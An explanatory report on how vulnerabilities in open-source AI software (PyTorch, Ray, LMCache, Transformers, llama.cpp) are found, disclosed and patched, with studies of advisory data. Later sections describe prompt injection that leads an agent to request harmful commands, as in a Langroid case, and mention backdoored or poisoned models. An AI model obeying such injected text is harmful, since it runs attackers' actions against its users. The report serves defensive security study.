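# How vulnerabilities in open-source AI software are found and disclosed

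## AI software, its vulnerabilities and how they are disclosed

AI software is software for training, storing, serving or connecting AI models. It includes the code around a model but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Much AI software is open source, which means anyone may read the code, run it and propose changes, while maintainers, who are often unpaid, decide which changes to accept. Like all software, it contains vulnerabilities, mistakes that let someone do what the software's security rules forbid, such as running commands on another person's server. Often an outsider finds a vulnerability and tells the maintainers privately, and both keep it secret until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

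### The layers of AI software

A company that runs its own chatbot typically depends on several layers of such software. The lowest is a training framework such as PyTorch, a widely used library for the Python programming language. Developers use it to define a model and adjust its weights, then save the result in a model file, or checkpoint, in a format such as Safetensors. An inference server such as vLLM loads the file and answers many users' requests at once. If the job is too big for one machine, a distributed computing system such as Ray spreads it over many. At the top, an agent framework such as LlamaIndex connects the model to documents, databases and tools.

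Each layer has its own weak points. Traffic between the machines in a vLLM cluster is insecure by default, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), and only an isolated network protects it. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 17 instances of SQL injection across LlamaIndex's database modules. SQL injection lets an outsider's text change what a database query does.

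Dong and colleagues also give a rough idea of the field's size. They searched GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, and kept 688 projects that supply reusable AI software. Of these, 373 were agent frameworks, 149 were serving software and only 21 were for training and general platforms. Those 21 were 3.1% of the projects but had 8.6% of the stars (users' bookmarks). The field is also young. Of the 688 projects, 124 were created in 2023, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026. These counts are incomplete because a search by topic and keyword misses projects that describe themselves differently.

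### Why a model file can run code

The way PyTorch has traditionally saved model weights creates a risk, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that `torch.save` writes an archive that stores the raw numbers in separate files, next to a file named `data.pkl` that holds everything else needed to rebuild the original Python objects. The `data.pkl` file uses pickle, Python's own format for saving objects.

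Like a small program, a pickle file consists of a sequence of instructions, which *DITTO* (2026) calls a pickle byte stream. An interpreter inside Python carries them out in order until it reaches a stop instruction. One instruction can import a function by name, and another can call it with arguments from the file. In a legitimate checkpoint, the function is one of PyTorch's own and wraps the stored numbers into a tensor, the multi-dimensional array that models compute with. An attacker substitutes a function that runs operating-system commands. These commands run when the victim calls `torch.load`, before the model is used. This is called unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding an object from a file in a way that can run code hidden inside it.

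Published explanations of pickle attacks are sometimes wrong. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* gives a sample attack that pickles a string containing a destructive command, and says the command runs when the file is loaded. Python would only return the string, because nothing in the file is an instruction to call a function.

PyTorch's developers responded with a restricted loader, which users switch on with the setting `weights_only=True`. While reading a file, it refuses to import anything outside a short list of functions and classes needed to rebuild tensors and a few basic types. In *BC-Breaking Change* the developers called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" and announced that the restricted loader would become the default in version 2.6, following warnings since version 2.4.

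*PickleBall* (2025) surveyed 1,426 model repositories and found that 219 of them (15.4%) held at least one pickle model that the restricted loader rejects. One popular example is a model for recognising names in English text, which has over a million downloads and comes with a library called flair. Functions in libraries like this turn the restriction off, so users have to rely on scanners and their own judgement. Hugging Face's scanner raised a warning about a benign file in the flair model. The *PickleBall* researchers established that the file was benign only by reading through the library's source code, which few users will do for every download.

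The restricted loader has also failed to block malicious files. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, reports that in version 2.5.1 and earlier a malicious file could run commands through `torch.load` even when users had chosen the safe option, `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6.0 fixed this flaw, but another was found later, as described below. PyTorch's documentation acknowledges that memory corruption "might still be possible", and the page for PyTorch's *torch.load* still carries the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

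A more thorough solution is to use a file format that contains no instructions. A Safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes, which lists the tensors and their shapes, followed by the raw numbers. It has no place for a function call. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the format is now the default on the company's Hub, the largest public collection of models, and in April 2026 the project joined the foundation that hosts PyTorch, vLLM and Ray. In July PyTorch (2026) released version 2.13, in which `torch.load` opens Safetensors files directly. *Models Are Codes* (2024) lists other formats between the two extremes, such as TensorFlow's SavedModel, whose custom operators may let an attacker run code, though with more effort. Even a format with no executable content needs a careful loader, since a malformed file may overflow the memory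 set aside for it.

### Vulnerabilities, model flaws and whose mistake it is

A file that is safe to load can still contain a model that behaves badly. Someone may have poisoned the training data, or planted a back door that makes a particular phrase or image trigger a wrong answer. A model may also follow instructions hidden in a document that a user asked it to summarise. Unwanted behaviours like these, which come from the model itself, are called model flaws here. Loading the weights from Safetensors does not prevent them, and a maintainer usually cannot fix them by correcting a line of code and issuing a new version. Model flaws have their own research and their own reporting problems. The subject here is mistakes in the code, though one incident can involve both, as when an agent framework passes a manipulated model's output straight to a command line.

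Deciding which project is responsible for a coding mistake takes some care. Under PyTorch's security policy (*SECURITY.md*), harm from loading an untrusted model is not a vulnerability in PyTorch, because the developers have told users not to do it. LLaMA-Factory, a popular tool for adapting models, let a user of its web page name the location of an adapter (a small set of extra weights) and then passed that file to `torch.load`, so a stranger could choose what code the server ran. This was classed as a vulnerability in LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2025-53002. The call to `torch.load` is the same in both cases, but only LLaMA-Factory had taken responsibility for keeping strangers out. Any count of vulnerabilities in AI software therefore depends partly on what each project takes responsibility for.

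### The life of a report

The second failure of PyTorch's restricted loader, CVE-2026-24747, shows the usual steps of disclosure and some departures from them. Disclosure begins with the finder, the person, team or AI tool that discovers the vulnerability. The advisory, republished by OSV (2026) as *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, credits Ji'an Zhou. The loader did not check that an instruction for adding a dictionary entry was being applied to a dictionary, or that a file contained the amount of data it declared. An attacker could use a malicious checkpoint to exploit these gaps, corrupting memory and possibly running their own code.

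A finder then normally builds a proof of concept, an input or procedure that shows the vulnerability can be triggered. For a fault like this one, it would be a specially made checkpoint. Without a proof of concept, maintainers have to work out for themselves whether the danger is real.

The finder then reports the vulnerability privately. PyTorch's maintainers ask for reports through a GitHub form that only they can read, and the embargo, or period of secrecy, starts when the report is submitted. Finders commonly allow 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research. In the PyTorch case, there seems to have been little secrecy. The CVE record links to a discussion in PyTorch's public issue tracker, and *PT-2026-5024* (2025), an entry in the security firm Positive Technologies' database, dates first publication to 17 September 2025,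 four months before the official advisory. If that date is right, an attentive attacker could have known about the vulnerability months before ordinary users did.

The maintainers then triage the report, deciding whether it is real, whether it matters for security and how urgent it is. vLLM has a team for this. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, the team also works with the finder, drafts the advisory and arranges for the fix and advisory to come out together. A smaller project may have only one maintainer, who also has a day job. Reports can stall at this point even in large projects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026), published in March, describes another deserialization fault in PyTorch. It noted that an exploit was public and that the project had been told of the problem through a pull request (a proposed change to the code) but "has not reacted yet".

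Once maintainers accept a report, they write a fix, check that it removes the cause without breaking anything, and release a new version. The fix for CVE-2026-24747 was released in PyTorch 2.10.0. Companies that build the software into their own products then have to repeat this work for those products. An older version of vLLM's policy allowed the team to warn such companies privately, typically a few days before release. Red Hat apparently had no advance warning of the PyTorch vulnerability, since the timeline it added to the CVE record lists the report as reaching it 48 minutes after publication.

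GitHub reserved a CVE number on 26 January 2026, the advisory appeared the next evening, and the CVE record followed about an hour later.

Installing fixes is the slow part of the process. In November 2026, ten months after the advisory, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed two releases of the operating system, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. Some users cannot upgrade at all. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, one such user describes copying ten changes by hand into an old version to fix the 2025 vulnerability, and getting a series of errors. The reply was that fixing so old a version made little sense and that the vulnerability mattered only to people who load untrusted models. Other kinds of software have similar delays. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that in large organisations a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90%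 of machines.

### The public records

Once a vulnerability is public, it carries several labels, which later figures in this report use. The CVE record gives it a standard number so that everyone can identify the same fault. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the numbering system, and other organisations, including GitHub, issue numbers within it. A GitHub Security Advisory is a structured notice about a package and its affected versions, which lets automated tools warn the projects that use it. CWE is a catalogue of types of weakness. MITRE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) assigns two of these types, CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data) and CWE-94 (code injection).

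CVSS rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The PyTorch fault scores 8.8, which the formula derives from several judgements: the attack can come over a network, is not complex and requires no account on the victim's machine, though the victim must load the file, and success would badly damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score measures how bad an attack could be, not whether anyone has carried one out. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities that are known to have been exploited in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The earlier hole in `weights_only` scored 9.3 under a newer version of CVSS, yet OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) marks it as absent from the catalogue.

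As a result, assessments of the same fault can differ widely. Red Hat rated CVE-2026-24747 "Important", while Debian's team called it a minor issue. CISA's analysts noted on 30 January that they knew of no exploitation and that a successful attack would give total control. Positive Technologies calls the vulnerability "fully weaponized", which would mean that a working attack exists, not that anyone has used it. Anyone who counts "critical" vulnerabilities relies on one of these assessments and should say which.

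### Who the finders are

Some finders are volunteers who run into a crash while using the software and investigate it. Others look for vulnerabilities to earn bug bounties, which are payments for valid reports. Security firms look for them to protect customers and build their reputations. Academics test new methods on real projects and report what they find. For example, Dong and colleagues, from two universities and the technology company Tencent, found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in AI software. When the paper was written, maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE numbers.

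Since 2024, AI agents, which plan and carry out a search largely by themselves, have also found vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues date the start to Google's Big Sleep, which reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real code that year. Entrants in a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA followed in 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human help. These examples concern software in general. The categories of finder also overlap, since the tool that Dong and colleagues used was itself a set of AI agents. The public record often does not show which kind of finder was involved. For CVE-2026-24747, the source of the discovery is listed as "UNKNOWN", and a name in the credits does not show what tools that person used.

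### Three questions and the evidence on them

How do outsiders find, report and publish vulnerabilities in AI software, and where does the process stall? Have AI tools changed the pace and scale of this process? What does a finder need access to: the source code, a model's weights, a running system, a powerful AI model?

Case reports give the most detail on how vulnerabilities are found, but people write them when the case makes a good story. Studies of advisories cover more cases, but only published ones. Experiments can compare tools fairly, though the researchers choose the targets, which may be easier or harder than the average project. Maintainers can describe the invalid reports that don't appear in any database, but each account covers only one project. The largest claims about AI discovery come from the companies that build the models, and Lbath and colleagues complain that such claims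 vary in how much a human contributed and how many of the findings held up. Public vulnerability records are the best source on pace, but they are mostly about non-AI software. Lbath and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 CVE records from a decade, whereas Dong and colleagues' main dataset for AI software, which goes back to January 2024, has 251 vulnerabilities in 18 projects.

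## Case reports: how individual vulnerabilities were found, reported and fixed

An attacker could exploit the PyTorch vulnerability described above only if a victim opened a malicious file. Other vulnerabilities require only a network connection, because AI software often consists of several programs on several machines that take instructions from one another. Finders and maintainers disagree about whether the software should keep strangers out by checking who is connecting, or whether the operator (the person or company running it) should do so by closing off the network. The four cases below, which concern Ray, LMCache, Hugging Face's Transformers library and llama.cpp, raise this question in different forms.

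### Ray's missing login

Users of Ray submit jobs through a web interface, and the cluster runs whatever commands a job contains. For years the interface had no login. In 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox reported that anyone who could reach it could run commands on the cluster. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2023-48022.

Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, disputed the report. Ray is designed to run the code that users send it, and its documentation told operators to keep it on a strictly controlled network. Anyscale therefore regarded the missing login as a design decision. It fixed four other vulnerabilities reported at about the same time, but not this one. It said it would offer a login in a later version as an extra layer of protection. The CVE record is labeled "disputed".

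In March 2024 another security firm, Oligo Security, reported that attackers had been taking over Ray clusters since the previous September, stealing credentials and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo also argued that the "disputed" label had itself done harm, because some scanning tools leave out disputed records and so never warned operators. Both sides could cite the attacks as evidence. The victims had put Ray on the open internet against the developers' advice, but Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, so the advice was not reaching everyone who needed it.

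### How a website could reach Ray

A developer who runs Ray only on a laptop, where other machines can't reach it, appears to have followed Anyscale's advice. But other programs on the laptop can still reach Ray, including the web browser, which runs code from every site the developer visits.

Browsers normally prevent a page from one site from reading another site's data. An attacker can get around this with DNS rebinding. The attacker serves a page from a domain they own, then changes the domain's network address to that of the visitor's own machine. Because the domain name hasn't changed, the browser treats Ray, running on that machine, as part of the same site and lets the page communicate with it.

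Ray's developers had foreseen attacks from websites, so Ray rejected any request whose User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla", as it does in nearly all browsers. However, the web standard for such requests allows a page to change this header, and in Firefox and Safari a malicious page could do so to get past the check. The victim only had to visit a malicious site, or an ordinary site that displayed a malicious advertisement.

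This vulnerability became CVE-2025-62593. It was public by 26 November 2025 and was fixed in Ray 2.52.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025). The code that OSV links to the fix includes a routine for loading authentication tokens, so the release apparently also contained work on the login that Ray had lacked. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*, the official record, lists the source of the discovery as "UNKNOWN". The advisory, in the copy that GitLab publishes, alludes to the old dispute by saying that attackers can run code on Ray, "This time in a development context".

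The vulnerability scored 9.4 out of 10, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it "Important" rather than "Critical" because the victim has to visit a malicious site. Two days after publication, CISA's analysts noted that a proof of concept existed and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack.

SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that in August 2026 CISA announced that attackers were exploiting the vulnerability and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it. By then the fix had been available for almost nine months, so the people still at risk were those who had not upgraded. The number of victims is not known. SC Media adds that an attacker can use the same route against other Ray machines on a developer's network, so the developer's laptop may be only the first target.

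### LMCache: published without a fix

LMCache speeds up inference servers such as vLLM by storing the intermediate results a language model computes when it reads text, so that the server can reuse them when the same text appears again. In multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the programs running the model connect to it over the network.

Yuval Moravchick, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, found that LMCache's server would run a stranger's code. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server does not check who is connecting and unpacks one type of message with pickle. It unpacks the message's contents before checking the message's type, so code hidden in the message has already run by the time of the check. In the project's official container images (ready-made packages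 for running the software), the server runs as root, the account with full control of the system.

This is the same unsafe deserialization that makes PyTorch checkpoints dangerous, except that nobody has to download or open anything. The mistake had been in LMCache since version 0.3.9, released in October 2025.

An outsider could exploit the vulnerability only if the server accepted connections from other machines, which it does not do by default. An operator who wants several machines to share a cache has to give the server an address that the others can reach, and JFrog's severity score of 9.8 applies to a server set up this way. The project's own example for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, starts the server listening on every network interface. This weakens the default as a defence for the developers, because an operator who copied the example exposed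 the server by following the project's instructions.

JFrog published the vulnerability, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, when no fixed version existed and LMCache had issued no advisory. It is unclear why JFrog published then. The maintainers may not have replied, as happened with SGLang, another inference server with pickle vulnerabilities. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM framework RCE vulnerabilities* says SGLang's maintainers had not responded by the time of publication, even though CERT/CC, which mediates between finders and developers, was involved. SGLang later fixed the problems in version 0.5.10. Another possibility is that security problems in LMCache were already becoming public. On 6 October, a GitHub user had opened six public reports about the project, alleging among other things that several of its network services would run commands without a login.

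With no fix available, operators could only restrict network access to the port. JFrog advised them to expose it only to the local machine or a trusted cluster network. It warned that a firewall would reduce the risk but not remove it, because any machine that could still connect could run code.

The fix came nine days later. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-written database entry based on the advisory of 16 October, says that version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a format that accepts only a fixed list of data types. In the new version, the example deployments also listen only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. None of these changes adds a login, so anyone who reaches the port can still try to communicate with the cache, but can no longer use pickle to run their own code on it.

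The safe default that JFrog described covered only one of LMCache's network services. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more vulnerabilities published later on 7 October, all in services that had no login. One was in a management server that could reveal passwords and keys in the system's settings, and in version 0.5.5 that server listened on every network interface by default. Another was in a service that ran scripts for anyone able to reach it. Vuln.today listed no public exploit code for any of the four, or for the one in JFrog's advisory. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to check whether someone had already broken in.

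### Transformers: a setting that failed to keep code out

Most people load models from Hugging Face's Hub with the Python library Transformers. A single command downloads a model's weights and a configuration file, `config.json`, and assembles the model. Some models include their own Python code, which the library runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Many organisations forbid their staff to set this option.

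Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes how the firm got past this setting and is unusually open about the method. The researchers followed the downloaded data through the source code, from its arrival to each point where it affects what the program does, with no particular mistake in mind. Early on, they found a loop that copies every field of `config.json` into the library's internal settings. They then listed the settings the developers had meant to be private and traced where the code used each one.

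One private setting selects the kernel (a small, fast routine, usually written for a graphics processor) for a step called attention. Since March 2025 the library had been able to download kernels from the Hub, where anyone can upload one. If the setting contained a name of the form "owner/repository", the library downloaded that Python package and imported it without showing a warning, which ran the code inside. An attacker could publish a harmful package, name it in the configuration of an attractive model, and wait for people to load the model.

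The developers had anticipated part of the danger. When the library read a configuration, it discarded any value for the public version of this setting but kept the private version. It removed the private version only when writing a configuration file, which does not protect against a file written by an attacker. Pluto regards the vulnerability as a combination of three design decisions that look harmless separately: copying every field, filtering out only one of the setting's two names, and importing downloaded kernels without asking.

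The vulnerable path appeared in version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025. Pluto reported it on 23 February 2026 to huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. Huntr's automated triage closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from two years earlier and lowered the researcher's credibility score. Pluto then tried a private report on GitHub. A Hugging Face maintainer proposed a fix on 2 March but said the GitHub report might not have notified the right people, so Pluto also emailed the company's security team. Version 5.3.0 came out with the fix on 4 March, nine days after Pluto's first report.

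After the fix, the library no longer copies the dangerous private setting, or a similar one, from a configuration file. It also downloads kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection only if the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones protects users only if the developers think of every dangerous field, including those they add later.

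Users heard about the problem much later. The release notes for 5.3.0 listed "a security vulnerability" among the kernel repairs, without explaining it or giving its severity. The CVE record, CVE-2026-4372, followed on 24 May, 81 days after the fix, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates Pluto's announcement to 4 June. An attacker watching the project's public code could have learned of the vulnerability long before most users, because a proposed change titled "Fix kernels security issue" was visible there two days before the release.

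Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions between August and March. That figure greatly overstates the number of people at risk, because the attack works only where an optional package called `kernels` is installed, and that package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto argues that this requirement "concentrated rather than reduced the risk", because machines with the package tend to be servers holding valuable credentials, but by its own figures the requirement also reduced the risk. The write-up describes no attack that used the vulnerability. It does mention a malicious repository on the Hub that reached 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, even though victims had to run a suspicious script themselves.

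Users were slow to upgrade. Weekly downloads of fixed versions overtook those of vulnerable ones only after 32 days, and almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto blames the quiet release notes. They probably contributed, but the figures cannot show by how much, since many projects pin their dependencies to a particular version. Debian was also slow to fix the PyTorch vulnerability, even though it had a detailed advisory.

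Pluto, which found the vulnerability, proposed a severity score of 9.6, but the developers at Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8. Pluto says the vulnerability affects versions from 4.56.0 up to the last one before 5.3.0, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. If Pluto is right, a scanner that relies on the public record will raise false alarms about versions before 4.56.0.

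### llama.cpp: a check that zero switched off

Llama.cpp is a program that lets people run language models on their own computers, including ordinary laptops. If a model is too large for one machine, an optional component called the RPC server lets other machines share the work. The main machine sends the server tensors and instructions for what to do with them.

Llama.cpp is written in C and C++, so its programmers have to prevent it from writing to the wrong part of its own memory. The RPC server therefore has to check each instruction it receives from other machines. Before copying one tensor over another, for example, it should confirm that the destination lies inside the memory set aside for the copy. Faisal reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) that the server skipped this check if the destination tensor had zero elements. An attacker could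 then write data elsewhere in memory, which might crash the server or let the attacker run code on it.

The llama.cpp maintainers fixed this vulnerability in build b12658 on 24 November 2026. Two days later the security firm VulnCheck published it as CVE-2026-137567. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives a severity of 9.3 and does not name a finder. It lists no public exploit, and the vulnerability was not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Users could have upgraded in the two days before the details came out, but new llama.cpp builds are released constantly, and most users would have had little reason to pick out this one until the announcement.

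NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes an earlier vulnerability in the same server, which skipped all its memory checks if a different field, the one identifying a tensor's buffer, was zero. The maintainers fixed that in build b8492. The newer vulnerability affects builds from b11450 onwards, so it entered the code after that fix. It is a vulnerability variant, meaning the same mistake written differently in another part of the project.

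An outside researcher had also examined the server more than a year earlier, in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025). GGML is the library that does llama.cpp's calculations. Not every report led to a fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* records another fault in the code that reads incoming tensors, which a remote attacker can use to trigger an internal check. GitHub's tracker closed the report automatically because nobody had responded to it, and Debian listed both of its packaged versions as vulnerable.

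The developers have long described the RPC server as experimental and warned users not to run it on an open network. For that reason, they and the finder of an earlier crash agreed to move the discussion from a private advisory to the public tracker. The experimental label lowers expectations but does not stop people from using the server, and the developers still fixed both memory vulnerabilities.

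### Whose job is it to keep strangers out?

The developers' case is strongest for Ray. Ray has to run other people's code, and checking that code can't reliably separate harmful jobs from useful ones. A closed network protects the whole cluster at once, including parts that a login on one interface would leave exposed. Many operators already have such a network, and it would be wasteful for every component inside it to check identities again. The developers can add that they documented all this, and that labelling intended behaviour "critical" makes security teams spend time on something no patch will change.

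Finders reply that the trusted network this argument assumes often doesn't exist. The victims Oligo identified had no closed network. A developer's laptop did in effect have one, but a website could get in through the browser. Even in a well-run cluster, an attacker who takes over one unimportant machine can reach every service that trusts other machines in the cluster, which is why JFrog said a firewall could only lower the risk.

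Operators can also leave a network open while trying to close it. OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* describes how vLLM let operators set a private address for traffic between machines and passed it to a PyTorch component. PyTorch used the address only for outgoing connections and listened on every network interface. After receiving a private report, PyTorch's developers answered that this behaviour was intentional, so vLLM's maintainers wrote a workaround. PyTorch's design and the vLLM maintainers' expectation that the address would be respected were both legitimate, but operators, who had no part in either decision, were exposed until the workaround arrived.

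Asking whether a service needs to run code from whoever connects to it resolves much of the disagreement. Ray does need to, so anyone whose job it accepts controls the machine, and only a login or a closed network will help. LMCache and llama.cpp's RPC server only need to store numbers or calculate with them. They ran strangers' code because of mistakes, the use of pickle in LMCache and a missing check in llama.cpp, which their developers could correct without adding a login. Developers may leave out a password because they consider the network trusted, but that is a poor reason to leave such mistakes unfixed, since one malicious connection could then take control of the machine.

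The same question arises with Transformers, but there the untrusted party is whoever made the model that the user chose to load. Hugging Face had taken responsibility for keeping unwanted code out by offering a setting for that purpose, and it does not seem to have disputed that the failure was its own to fix. Similarly, Anyscale had declined to build a login for Ray, but once it added a browser check to block websites, any way for a website to get past the check was plainly a vulnerability in Ray.

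Defaults and examples matter more in practice than statements about responsibility. Most operators will copy a working example before they read a security policy. If the example listens on every network interface, the developers have in effect chosen that setting for the operator, regardless of the documentation. LMCache's maintainers seem to have accepted this, since they corrected the examples along with the code.

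Operators get much the same advice whoever is at fault. Pluto showed that the fault lay in the library, but still advises operators to load models in an isolated process with no credentials and no outgoing connections. It notes that PyTorch's `weights_only` setting had failed in a similar way about a year earlier, and expects more such failures.

### How far these cases generalise

Case reports are good evidence of how a vulnerability works and of the order of events. They include details that a database entry would not, for example, that huntr's automated triage had closed a valid report, or that LMCache's own example overrode its safe default.

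These cases are poor evidence of what is usual, because reports that maintainers handled uneventfully or never answered leave much less of a public record. The dates don't suggest a typical delay either. Publication came 81 days after the fix for Transformers, two days after for llama.cpp and nine days before for LMCache. The time from report to fix is known only for Transformers, because Pluto published a full timeline. A finder whose report led to a fix in nine days has more reason to publish a timeline than a maintainer who took a year.

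## Studies of public advisories: what kinds of vulnerabilities AI software has

Several groups of researchers have counted the mistakes described in public advisories, bug bounty reports and developers' discussions to find out which are common in AI software. They also ask whether AI software has its own types of vulnerability, which finders would need new methods to look for. If it doesn't, the methods that work on other software should mostly work on AI software too.

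### The most common mistakes

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's advisory database for entries from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models. Their search words included general terms such as "llm", model families such as "llama", and tools such as LangChain and vLLM. They found 295 advisories about 133 packages.

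*Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) instead draws on 6,427 bug bounty reports from huntr, some about AI projects and some about other software. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the Python packages imported by the code of 52 open-source language models and reports 890 recorded vulnerabilities in those packages.

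| | Shifat and colleagues: 295 advisories | Ayala and Garcia: bounty reports on AI projects | Liu and colleagues: 890 vulnerabilities in imported packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | Code injection, 24 (8%) | Path traversal, 11.3% | Denial of service, 262 (29%) |
| 2 | Command injection, 22 (7%) | Improper access control, 7.6% | Out-of-bounds memory access, 62 (7%) |
| 3 | Unsafe deserialization, 22 (7%) | Denial of service, 5.9% | Buffer overflow, 53 (6%) |
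| 4 | Operating-system command injection, 19 (6%) | Operating-system command injection, 5.5% | Information exposure, 50 (6%) |
| 5 | Cross-site scripting, 19 (6%) | Stored cross-site scripting, 4.2% | Null pointer error, 46 (5%) |
| Rated high or critical | 65% | 72% | 35% |

In code injection, a program runs text from outside as if it were its own code. In command injection, the text becomes part of a command, often an operating system command. Path traversal lets an outsider name a file outside the folder the program is supposed to stay in. Cross-site scripting runs an attacker's script in another user's browser, and a denial-of-service attack crashes a program or makes it too slow to use.

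The exact order means little because the CWE catalogue has one entry for command injection and a narrower one for operating-system commands. If few advisories carry both labels, the two together are more common in Shifat's sample than code injection.

The larger differences arise because the samples contain different software. TensorFlow, Google's framework for training models, dominates Liu's sample, with 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021. Much of TensorFlow is written in C++, where a missing check can crash the program or corrupt its memory, as in llama.cpp. Shifat's sample consists largely of newer packages that pass text between users, models, databases and command lines, where injection is the typical mistake. Liu's count also includes software that isn't specific to AI, such as Django, which is for building websites, and Ansible, which is for configuring servers. These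 two and TensorFlow account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities.

Shifat and colleagues conclude that language-model software has produced no new type of coding mistake. Their method makes that result likely, because advisory writers pick a label from an existing catalogue, and nearly any mistake will fit one of its entries. But the conclusion also agrees with the cases above, since LMCache's use of pickle and llama.cpp's missing memory check would be familiar to any security researcher.

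AI software may still have an unusual mix of flaws. Of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues examined in detail, at least six involved missing authentication, the flaw at issue in Ray. The share is 1.8% for GitHub advisories in general, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI-associated fixes that uses other advisories as a baseline. Six cases are too few to give a reliable percentage, and the two studies cover different months. But the difference would make sense if developers of AI software often leave it to the operator to restrict access.

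### What a weakness label leaves out

A CWE label describes the mistake in the code but not how an attacker reaches it. To capture the attacker's route, Shifat and colleagues used a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. They removed 35 advisories about packages unrelated to language models, then drew 100 at random from the other 260. Two researchers read each one and assigned it to one or more categories.

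The supply chain category, which covers risks from compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, applied to 44 of the 100. Excessive agency, in which a model has more freedom or permissions than is safe, applied to 20. Prompt injection, in which text makes a model behave in ways its operator did not intend, applied to 18.

The supply chain figure is hard to interpret because a mistake in any library is a supply-chain risk for everyone who builds on it, and the 44 advisories in this category carried 37 different CWE labels. The combinations of categories are more informative. In seven advisories, prompt injection and excessive agency appeared together with improper output handling, which means using a model's output without checking it. In a typical attack of this kind, the attacker's text leads the model to request a harmful action, the software passes the request on unchecked, and a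 tool with too many permissions carries it out. The advisory may then carry the CWE label "command injection", as it would if no model were involved.

The paper's main example is spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a Python library for analysing text. It builds prompts from templates, which are texts with gaps for the program to fill in. Some template languages also allow instructions, so an attacker who can supply the template may be able to run code on the machine that fills it in. The advisory classes this as code injection. Shifat and colleagues accept the label but point out that it leaves out the prompts and model output that, in their account, carry the attack.

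The rest of the record does not help much. The description in GCVE's *GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h* (2025), a copy of GitHub's entry, is a single sentence that names the template field but does not explain what the template is for or who can change it. Readers who want to know more have to follow links to the public issue, the fix and a write-up that the security firm Hacktive Security published four weeks later. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25362* (2025) collects these links. The records also differ in how they label and score the vulnerability. GitHub rates it "high" and adds a second, more specific label for template engines, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25362* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has only the code injection label and a "critical" score of 9.8.

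This attack may well not need a model at all. A program normally fills in a template before it sends the prompt, so the attacker's code could run before the model receives anything. If so, the spacy-llm case shows how little an advisory explains, but it is a poor example of a danger that comes from the model.

### How many vulnerabilities need a model?

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, count only vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. In one of their examples, from the agent framework Langroid, an attacker gets the agent to write a malicious expression into a plan for querying data. The program then evaluates the expression, which can run commands on the machine. Unsafe deserialization in Transformers does not qualify, because a malicious model file exploits it while loading, before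 the model has produced any output.

The researchers searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components on huntr's list and found 2,888. Five of the researchers labelled every case independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. Only 41 vulnerabilities (1.4%) needed a model. Ma and colleagues report a similar share, 11 of 1,229, for an older dataset. They left out cases with too little evidence, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

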